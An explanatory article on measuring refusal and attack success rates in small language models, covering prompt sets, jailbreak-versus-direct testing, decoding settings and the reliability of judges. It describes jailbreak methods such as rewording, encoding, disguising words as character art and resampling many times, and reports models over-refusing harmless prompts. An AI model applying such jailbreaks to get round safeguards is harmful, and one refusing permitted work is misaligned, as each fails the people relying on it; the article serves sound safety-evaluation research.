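# How Often Small Language Models Refuse Harmful Requests: Direct Prompts, Jailbreaks and Filters

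## What small models are and what a refusal rate measures

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A small language model has at most about 5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone or a laptop, while the biggest models have hundreds of billions and need several high-end chips in a data centre to answer a single question. Small models include Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Google's Gemma models (1 to 4 billion), Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 (0.6 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion).

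The 5 billion parameter limit is a convention. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Small Language Models* because in September 2024 models with 7 billion parameters still ran mostly in the cloud, and they warned that "small" would come to include larger models as devices gained memory. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting a model into a mobile game, sets the limit at 3 billion. The survey *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) finds no accepted threshold. Two papers about "small models" may therefore have tested models of quite different sizes, so it helps to check which models each one used before comparing their numbers.

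Memory limits the size of model a device can run. A weight in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 gigabytes to hold its weights. That is a lot for a phone, so phones and laptops usually run copies with 4 bits per weight (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). Such a copy needs its own safety test. At the bottom of the size range, the 0.3-billion-parameter model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) takes up 173 megabytes on an iPad Pro.

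People accept a weaker model because the text never leaves the device, which matters for private messages, and because the app's maker doesn't have to pay for servers. Many phone owners have a small model they didn't choose. Lu and colleagues report that recent Google and Samsung phones ship with Gemini Nano, which other apps can call, and that Apple builds its own model into iOS.

### What an offline model lacks

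When someone uses a hosted chatbot, the model runs on a company's servers and is one of several safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists others: the host can monitor use, limit how many requests an account sends, detect unusual patterns, cut off abusers and update the safeguards quickly. It notes that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Hosts can also run a filter, a separate component that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the model or harmful replies before they reach the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another may still work.

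An offline model comes with none of that by default. No server logs the conversation, and Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that this makes malicious use much harder to trace than calls to a cloud service. A phone also has little memory to spare for a powerful filter. The same situation arises with OpenAI's downloadable models, although they are too large to count as small here. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of the hosted service.

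A refusal rate is meant to measure a model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. An app maker can ship a filter alongside the model, but without one, only that tendency keeps the model from answering such requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a large amount of text, which teaches it to continue whatever text it is given but not to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in later training, usually in two steps.

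The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good replies and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. Most of the examples are ordinary questions and answers, but some are harmful requests paired with refusals.

The second step is preference training, where each example holds two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Write *w* for the preferred reply and *l* for the rejected one. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

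loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy, normally the model after fine-tuning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order change the weights most. The preferred reply would be the refusal for a harmful request and the helpful answer for a harmless request that sounds alarming.

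In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues put 1-billion-parameter models through both steps, using safety examples from three public datasets in the fine-tuning step. Microsoft used safety data in both steps for its Phi-3 models and repeated the process over several rounds, as described in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). In each round, an internal red team (people whose job is to attack the model) probed the candidate model, and the developers turned what the team found into new training examples. Several rounds cut harmful output on the red team's own prompts by about 75% on average.

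The same document also shows the side effect, which is that models refuse harmless requests. These are called false refusals. On XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the unsafe prompts and 23.2% of the safe ones. Phi-2, an older Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, refused 1.5% of the unsafe prompts and 0.4% of the safe ones. Microsoft observed that models that refuse more unsafe prompts often refuse more safe ones too. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore hard to interpret without the false refusal rate.

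This training gives the model a statistical tendency to refuse, which is spread through the weights and not enforced by any line of code. The tendency can fail on wording unlike anything in the training data. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training, as Kaya notes, so a refusal rate describes only the model as released.

### What the two rates count

To measure how often a model refuses, a tester sends it harmful prompts and sorts the replies. A direct prompt states a harmful request plainly. A jailbreak prompt rewords the request, or wraps it in other text, to keep the model from refusing. The judge, which decides whether a reply is harmful, may be a simple rule, a classifier, another language model or a person.

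The headline number in most studies is the attack success rate (ASR). Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, write it as a plain fraction:

ASR = number of prompts that get a harmful answer / total number of prompts

The word "attack" in the name is a little misleading, because researchers also use this fraction for direct prompts, which involve no attack. The refusal rate has the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of prompts that the model clearly declines.

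Both definitions depend on the word "harmful", which has to be defined carefully for a weak model. The benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if the result would not work, as with broken malicious code. Otherwise a model could look safe merely because it was bad at chemistry or programming. By this standard, an ASR measures willingness, and further measurement is needed to tell how much real damage a 1-billion-parameter model could do.

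Some studies make several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1% and 90 attempts, that is about 60%. The model is the same in both cases, so an ASR doesn't mean much without the number of attempts.

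### Why the rates need not add up to 100%

For a large, fluent model, subtracting the refusal rate from 100% often gives a close enough estimate of the attack success rate (ASR). For a small model it can overstate the ASR, because small models produce many incoherent replies that neither refuse nor answer, such as the same phrase over and over or a few paragraphs about something else.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful prompts and gets 60 refusals, 25 harmful answers and 15 incoherent replies. The refusal rate is 60% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. They add up to only 85% because the incoherent replies count toward neither. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would therefore overstate the number of harmful answers as 40, and subtracting the ASR would overstate the number of refusals as 75.

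Researchers do different things with the 15. The benchmark *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has only two labels, fulfilment and refusal, and nonsense goes under refusal because it gives no help with the request. Keyword matching, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compare, goes the other way and counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Chang and colleagues throw incoherent replies out first and compute the share of non-refusals among the rest. Applied to the same 100 replies (and supposing that no incoherent reply happens to contain a refusal phrase), the rules give:

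| What happens to the 15 incoherent replies | Harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| They get a label of their own | 25% | 60% |
| They count as refusals | 25% | 75% |
| They count as harmful answers | 40% | 60% |
| They drop out of the total | 29% | 71% |

The arithmetic in all four rows is correct. The first row is the most useful one to ask for, because a reader can work out the other three from it, but not the first from them.

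Real gaps can be wider than the one in the invented example. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) sent 2,100 prompts to Llama 3.2 3B. These were 300 harmful requests in plain English and six versions of each with changes such as emojis, odd spellings or encoded text. Only 1.38% of the replies were harmful, but 70.29% were safe responses, which included safe explanations and redirections as well as refusals. Another 28.10% were comprehension failures, in which the model misread the request, and the small remainder was too garbled to label. Subtracting the ASR from 100% would have given the impression that the model handled more than 98% of the prompts safely.

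The misreadings came mostly from the altered prompts. Across all five models in the study, which had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, comprehension failed on just 0.27% of the plain requests. Maddula also followed individual requests from one version to the next. In plain English, 343 replies from the five models were harmful; when the same requests arrived in encoded form, 299 of those became comprehension failures and 34 became safe responses. A tester who tracked only the ASR would have reported a large gain in safety, when for the most part the models had lost the thread. (The automatic judge called comprehension failure more readily than a human checker did on such prompts, so the 299 may be somewhat high.)

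The categories can also overlap, so their percentages can total more than 100%. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, separately scored the harmfulness and clarity of replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 70.8% of replies counted as harmful and 31.1% as neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. These add up to 101.9%, so some replies were in both groups. Those replies were confused text with harmful fragments.

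### Why small models needed their own tests

For some years there was little data on how often small models refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues reviewed four widely used benchmarks from 2024: HarmBench (33 models), SALAD-Bench (36), JailbreakBench (4) and SORRY-Bench (56). Most of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and only four across all the benchmarks had fewer than 5 billion.

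*HarmBench* reported that size made no difference to robustness within a model family. It compared only models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the smaller models used on phones, such as those with 1 billion parameters.

Unclear replies are also a practical reason to doubt that methods from large models carry over to small ones. In Pal's tests, the share of replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear answers was 1.4% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 31.1% for the half-billion one. (The small model ran locally in 4-bit form and the large one on a server, so size may not explain the whole difference.) A judge with only two labels barely distorts the large model's results but can badly distort the small model's. Yi and colleagues, who tested 13 small models before Wang and colleagues tested 59, switched to a different judge because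 off-topic replies noticeably inflated the ASR under rule-based matching.

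## Choosing the prompts and running the model

A refusal test starts with a list of harmful requests, and most testers take theirs from a public set. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a new set after finding repeated, vague and unanswerable prompts in the ones researchers were using. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, were after models that refuse too much, and wrote unsafe prompts as contrasts to safe ones. Six sets come up often in work on small models:

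| Set | Harmful prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Instructions written by a language model; a 50-prompt subset leaves out near-duplicates |
| *HarmBench* | 400 (text only) | 200 self-contained requests, 100 with a passage of background, 100 for copyrighted text |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | At least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, sexual content |
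| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Ten malicious intentions, mostly written by ChatGPT and then revised by hand |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 200 | Contrasts to 250 safe prompts |
| 70-question set | 70 | Five questions in each of 14 risk categories, drawn from AI companies' usage policies |

AdvBench is popular despite its faults. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that has learned to refuse that one request gets credit 24 times. They also found that MaliciousInstruct includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places. GPT-4 answers it readily, and it isn't a safety failure if a small model does too.

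StrongREJECT includes only prompts that the major providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. The questions were also meant to be simple enough for a moderately capable model, which helps when testing a model with 1 billion parameters. The drawback of keeping only refused prompts is that the set leaves out borderline requests.

A quarter of the text prompts in *HarmBench* ask for copyrighted material, and the scoring checks whether the protected text appears in the output. A small model may fail to reproduce the text because it never memorised it, so it makes sense to report those prompts separately.

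Wang and colleagues used the 70-question set to test their 59 models. They kept it small because they also had to run 12 jailbreak methods. To check this set, they sent direct prompts from five others, including AdvBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, and broadly the same model families were weak on all of them.

### How the categories move the result

Averaged over all their models and attack methods, Wang and colleagues found an ASR of 60.9% for questions about government decisions and 60.4% for illegal activity. It was 38.2% for financial advice, 31.3% for legal opinions and 17.5% for health consultations. A set made up of their three highest categories would give about 60%, and one made up of the three lowest about 26%, with the same models, attacks and judge. (Five questions per category is very few. The 95% interval for legal opinions runs from 8% to 55%, though the intervals for government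 decisions and health don't overlap.)

The categories also differ in what "harmful" means. Government decisions, financial advice, legal opinions and health consultations make up 20 of the 70 questions, and the risk there is mostly that someone will act on bad advice from an unqualified source. With a request for help with a weapon, the risk is that the model will give useful help. An average over both kinds of question is hard to interpret, and someone releasing a health app would need results for different categories than someone worried about weapons.

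Leaving out categories can also mislead, by hiding the ones where a model is weaker. In Pal's jailbreak tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave harmful answers to 88.3% of cybercrime prompts but only 54.4% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Some prompts used to test refusals aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read 160 prompts from an earlier study, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. The adult-content group included questions about using dating apps and about how subscription sites charge. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. The earlier study had reported ASRs of 31% to 52% on the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, and at least 80% in some categories. Many of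 the responses counted as successful attacks may just be answers to reasonable questions, so reading every prompt before running the test is worthwhile.

### Sending the same requests twice

Comparing the ASR for direct prompts with the ASR for jailbreak prompts can misstate the jailbreak's effect if the two sets contain different requests. For example, milder requests in the jailbreak set would raise its ASR whether or not the jailbreak worked.

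A paired design avoids this by sending each request first in plain form and then as a jailbreak. Pal took 400 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, 80 in each of five harm categories, and sent every one to twelve models in both forms. The jailbreak text wrapped around the requests came from published collections.

Pairing also shows what happened to each request. Let *b* be the number of requests that get a harmful answer only as a jailbreak, *c* the number that get one only when plain, and *n* the total. Then:

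change in ASR = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose 100 requests produce 20 harmful answers as plain prompts and 50 as jailbreaks. The records might show that 35 requests went from safe to harmful and 5 went from harmful to safe. The increase is 30 percentage points with a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 6.4 for two unrelated sets of 100. Using the same requests improves precision only modestly here, but it also shows the 5 that became safe, which two unrelated sets could not. Such cases can occur when a small model fails to follow a long or strangely worded prompt.

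Pal paired requests derived from AdvBench with jailbreaks from one collection and the remaining requests with jailbreaks from another, so differences between harm categories in the jailbreak phase may partly reflect the different jailbreaks. The plain request should also get as many attempts as the jailbreak, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, because some jailbreak methods collect up to 25 replies per request and a plain request would also succeed more often with 25 attempts.

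### Settings for the run

The chat template is the set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the chat model's reply begins. Developers normally use the same markers when they train the model to refuse requests. Without them, the model may continue the text of a request instead of responding to it. Wang and colleagues used each model's default template, as did Yi and colleagues.

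A system prompt is an instruction that the app puts before the conversation, such as to be polite or to discuss only cooking. Yi and colleagues used none, which suits a comparison of models on their own. Someone testing an app should use the app's own system prompt, since Chouldechova and colleagues list changing it among the ways to attack a model. In both cases, it helps to save the exact text that reached the model, including any markers.

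Studies also differ in how the model chooses each token. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable next token, so a second run should give the same reply. With sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. *HarmBench*, Yi and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used greedy decoding. Pal kept the default settings, so Llama 3.2 sampled at temperature 0.6 and Qwen2.5 at 0.7, while Phi-3.5-mini decoded greedily. Phi-3.5-mini also had the lowest ASR of the small models, and Pal acknowledges that decoding may have contributed.

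Greedy decoding makes studies easier to compare, but it shows only one of the replies a user might get. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, samples at temperature 0.8 by default. Nguyen and colleagues used that setting to test Llama 2 7B (slightly too large to count as small here) on 50 unchanged AdvBench requests. According to their Qwen3 judge, the model gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%. A tester can use greedy decoding to compare results with other studies, and also sample replies with the app's own settings.

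*HarmBench* found that changing the maximum reply length could change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword scoring of earlier studies, and fixed the limit at 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues used the same limit. They also saw models trained with DPO refuse at first and then comply later in the same reply. A short limit would cut off such a reply before the model complied, and it would be counted as a refusal.

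Wang and colleagues did five runs even with sampling off, because some randomness remained. Pal recommends at least three runs for models hosted on someone else's server.

### A biology test where the settings decided the result

Leaving out the chat template can make refusals disappear. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, wrote 75 biology prompts and gave them to five small models during a hackathon. Twenty-three were harmless, 30 were "dual-use" (about knowledge that serves both research and harm) and 22 came close to a real hazard. Some prompts were direct, and others used teaching, role-play or deliberately vague wording. The models sampled at temperature 0.7, and keyword rules and two larger language models were used together to label the replies.

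Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of the 75 prompts with its chat template and none without it. The study is small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 65 refusals don't show that the model was good at telling which prompts to refuse, because 23 of the prompts were harmless biology questions and it refused at least 13 of them.

| Model | Refused, harmless biology | Refused, close to a hazard |
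|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83% | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini | 87% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, with template | 87% of all 75 prompts | (no separate figure) |

Llama 3.2 1B was the only model with a wide gap in refusal rates between the two groups of prompts. Qwen and Phi-3-mini refused nearly everything in both groups, so their 95% refusal rate is not evidence that they can distinguish between the two.

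Gemma 2 hedged on all 22 prompts close to a hazard, meaning it neither refused nor committed to an answer. This was partly because many of the prompts named a category of request without asking for anything. DeLeeuw then used another language model, Qwen3 4B, to write 100 explicit prompts for each group. Gemma 2 refused 67 of the hazardous ones and answered 33, and it refused 16 of the harmless ones.

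DeLeeuw also tested both Gemma models on the 75 prompts with limits on reply length. Gemma 4 refused 65 prompts at full length, 16 with a 150-token limit and none with an 80-token limit. Gemma 2 refused none either at full length or with the 80-token limit. DeLeeuw attributes Gemma 4's drop to a model needing room to express a refusal.

That may be right, but models often refuse in their first sentence, which fits easily into 80 tokens. In a side test with the same limit, Gemma 2 refused a quarter of the questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms. (Psilocybin is illegal under US federal law but not toxic, and DeLeeuw wanted to see whether models refuse taboo requests more readily than dangerous ones. Three or four questions per group are too few to tell.) The judge may also have mislabelled replies that broke off early. DeLeeuw had already corrected a labelling bug that marked 29 of Gemma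 2's 75 replies as refusals.

The limit is realistic. DeLeeuw notes that apps often cap replies at 80 to 150 tokens to save time or money, so a tester should test the model at the app's own limit as well as at the standard 512 tokens.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Because researchers make so many choices, two published ASRs may measure quite different things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, made from one list of prompts, of how often a certain kind of attack would succeed in general. They argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they concern the same threat, meaning the same definition of success, the same range of harmful goals and the same limits on what the attacker may do. They also require each measurement to be valid, meaning that the prompts and the judge capture that threat.

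They liken this to a drug trial that compares the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year rate on an old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make the comparison valid.

The way attack studies count attempts can similarly change their results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method collected 392 replies to each request (8 under each of 49 sampling settings) and selected the most harmful-looking one, while the second collected only one reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 tries, as in the earlier example, and 98% over 392.

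They then ran their own test on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using the 100 MaliciousInstruct prompts and generating 49 replies per prompt under each setting. The chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

This is possible because an average doesn't show how the successes are spread across prompts. A single-try ASR of 20% could mean that 20 prompts out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, in which case the best-of-49 ASR is also 20%. It could also mean that every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, in which case the best-of-49 ASR is almost 100%. Higher temperatures moved the models towards the second pattern.

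Sending a plain prompt repeatedly can work about as well as using a jailbreak. Of the plain prompts sent 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. The judges differed, and the 160 prompts included the dating-app questions, so neither figure is a good measure of danger. Still, the comparison suggests that much of a best-of-50 score can come from making 50 attempts.

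A comparison of ASRs can be invalid even when the threat is the same. In one of the paper's worked examples, two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

Taken strictly, the argument would rule out most comparisons between papers, but the order of models seems more reliable than the numbers. Wang and colleagues found much the same weak and strong model families across six prompt sets. Nguyen and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B had the highest ASR of three models under all three of their judges. Their ranking of jailbreak methods was fragile, however. On Vicuna, one method went from 32 points ahead of another to 50 points behind after they changed the number of replies and searches allowed. A large gap between two models is decent evidence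 if several studies agree on it, unlike a ten-point gap between figures from two different papers.

### How many prompts are enough

Even a perfectly run test has sampling error, because another list of similar prompts would have given a somewhat different ASR. A 95% Wilson interval, which Pal reports for each ASR, gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96:

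interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

If a model gives 10 harmful answers to 70 prompts, its ASR is 14.3%. The part before the ± sign is 0.170, the part after it is 0.086 and the divisor is 1.055, so the interval runs from 7.9% to 24.3%. With 400 prompts and nearly the same rate, the interval narrows to between 11.2% and 18.0%.

| Harmful answers | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
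|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| 0 of 70 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| 10 of 70 | 14.3% | 8% to 24% |
| 57 of 400 | 14.3% | 11% to 18% |

The top row corresponds to one category of the 70-question set for a single model, and its range is close to useless. For the row below it, the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give a range of exactly 0% to 0% and suggest that the model never fails, so the Wilson formula is a better choice.

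Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many different prompts. Five runs of the same 70 questions still count as 70 prompts, and the 24 similar bomb requests in AdvBench count as far fewer than 24. The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that source of error.

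## Scoring the replies

Keyword rules, trained classifiers, general language models and people all make mistakes when judging replies, and mistakes are more likely when a reply is rambling or half-finished, as small models' replies often are.

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags as harmful. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless replies that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Low sensitivity makes the tested model look safer than it is, and a high false-positive rate makes it look more dangerous.

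### Keyword matching

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that keyword matching, the oldest method, is cheap and repeatable. On small models it goes wrong in both directions. Three paragraphs of nonsense contain no refusal phrase, so they count as harmful. On the other hand, Kaya found that many replies from Qwen2.5-3B opened with something like a refusal and then began to comply, and a rule that reads only the opening would count those as refusals. (Kaya couldn't use keywords anyway, because the test itself supplied the first words of each reply.)

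A keyword count can still be useful alongside a better judge. If 60% of replies contain a refusal phrase and the judge flags only 15% as harmful, about a quarter of the replies fall into neither group, and someone should read them.

### Trained classifiers

The *HarmBench* classifier is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, further trained to judge replies. It takes the reply and a description of the harmful behaviour, and outputs yes or no. Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe.

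A judge that looks only for unsafe text can misjudge whether a reply did what the prompt asked. Mu notes that a reply can be full of toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be polite.

Yi and colleagues switched to Llama Guard 3 after keyword matching inflated their results. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then scored as giving harmful answers to 64% of direct prompts but only 9% of jailbreak prompts that disguised a word as a picture made of typed characters. When they read the jailbreak replies, they found meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the classifier had labelled harmless. The 9% may well be a fair count of harmful answers, but it doesn't show whether the model would have refused a request it understood.

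Classifiers can also flag replies with no content. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier study whose classifier flagged replies that consisted only of special markers, such as the end-of-text marker. The researchers had to remove those replies before scoring.

### Language models as judges

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested how well small models that run on a laptop work as judges. Gao took 596 replies from the set that the *HarmBench* team had used to check its classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. The *HarmBench* classifier and three general language models then labelled the same replies. The general models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each reply complied.

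| Judge | Precision | Recall (sensitivity) | False-positive rate | ASR it would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier (13B) | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The last two columns are calculated from Gao's figures. People labelled 270 of the 596 replies (45%) harmful. Depending on the judge, the ASR for the same replies would have ranged from 3% to 53%. Qwen2.5-3B was usually right when it flagged a reply, but it found only 16 of the 270 harmful ones.

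The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, since the replies came from its own validation set. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the language models, so better wording might have raised their recall. Even so, a judge like Qwen2.5-3B needs checking before use.

Larger language models with more detailed instructions do much better. Mu ran six published judges on 400 human-labelled replies. Five used an "uncensored" version of the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, because an ordinary model may refuse to grade harmful text. The sixth was the *HarmBench* classifier, which agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time.

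The grading method from StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, reached 89.5%. A method called JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, reached 92.3%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The judge that asked for a single overall verdict did worst on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. (The JADES team also built this set of replies, but JADES came first on Mu's other set too.)

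The other set shows why accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. It held 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate, compared with 85.5% for the single-verdict judge. More than a third of the replies the single-verdict judge flagged were harmless.

Mu and Gao used different replies, instructions and judge sizes, so it isn't clear which difference made the language models so much better in Mu's tests. Both sets of results are a reason not to ask a small model for a one-word verdict. None of Mu's replies came from a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the 92.3% may not hold for the muddled text of a 1-billion-parameter model.

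### When judges do little better than chance

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They sent 100 *HarmBench* requests to four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as direct prompts and with four kinds of jailbreak. Gemma 3 1B was the only small model. A classifier trained on StrongREJECT's method picked out the replies that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of those from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

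Human reviewers judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The team then tested four other judges, including the *HarmBench* classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, these judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On replies to direct prompts, the *HarmBench* classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

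This result is hard to reconcile with Gao and Mu, who found the same *HarmBench* classifier right about 90% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the replies. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Many of the remaining replies looked harmful but weren't. The result shows that flagged replies can be mostly false alarms, but not that a judge does no better than chance in an ordinary test, where many replies are plain refusals.

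False alarms distort results most when a study makes many attempts at each request and stops at the first flagged reply, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. In one of the team's comparisons, a jailbreak method that relies on many attempts had the highest ASR before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

They advise collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that the model gave a harmful answer. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* flagged replies is harmful is 1 − 0.78^*N*, which is 22% for one reply, 71% for five and 92% for ten. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request may well misread the next in the same way. Collecting more flagged replies also takes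 more attempts, so this method helps to show whether a model can ever be made to answer, but not how often it answers on a single try. For a small test, it is simpler to have a person read the flagged replies.

### How well judges and people agree

People also disagree with each other. Schwinn's team re-checked 90 of the labels from the people they had hired and agreed on whether the reply was harmful in 95% of cases. In a separate exercise by Gao, two people independently labelled 80 replies and agreed on 75.

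The raw percentage can flatter a judge, since two labellers who both say "harmless" nearly all the time will agree often whatever they are reading. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 200 replies as harmful (30%), a person flags 80 (40%), and they agree on 170 (85%). By chance, they would both say "harmful" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of replies and "harmless" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.67.

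Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if nearly all the labels are the same. If two labellers each call 95 replies out of 100 harmful and they agree on 92, chance agreement is already 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. Nearly all of Gao's 80 replies were harmful, so Gao reported raw agreement instead of kappa. Kaya's results on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters show a milder form of this effect. The judge agreed with the human labels on 81% of replies from Llama 3.2 3B, with a kappa of 0.60, and on 90% of those from Qwen3 4B, with a kappa of 0.52. Because the two measures can rank results differently, it makes sense to report both raw agreement and kappa.

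Pal provides the clearest evidence that small models are harder to judge. It tested twelve models, with between half a billion and hundreds of billions of parameters, and one person re-checked about 80 replies from each. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models, and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weakest. Across the twelve models, the correlation between kappa and the ASR for jailbreak prompts was −0.96.

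Kappa is sensitive to the mix of labels, but that probably doesn't explain its drop on the weaker models. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1% on every model, and the person checked equal numbers of replies to direct and jailbreak prompts, kappa would be about 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reverse of the order that Pal found. The judge seems to make more mistakes on the weaker models, and Pal suspects that their incoherent replies are the cause. With 80 replies per model, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the drop from 0.91 to 0.71 fits a consistent pattern.

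Kappa doesn't show whether the judge flags too many replies or too few. The judge's confidence doesn't help either, since Pal found that it correlated only weakly (0.31) with agreement with the person.

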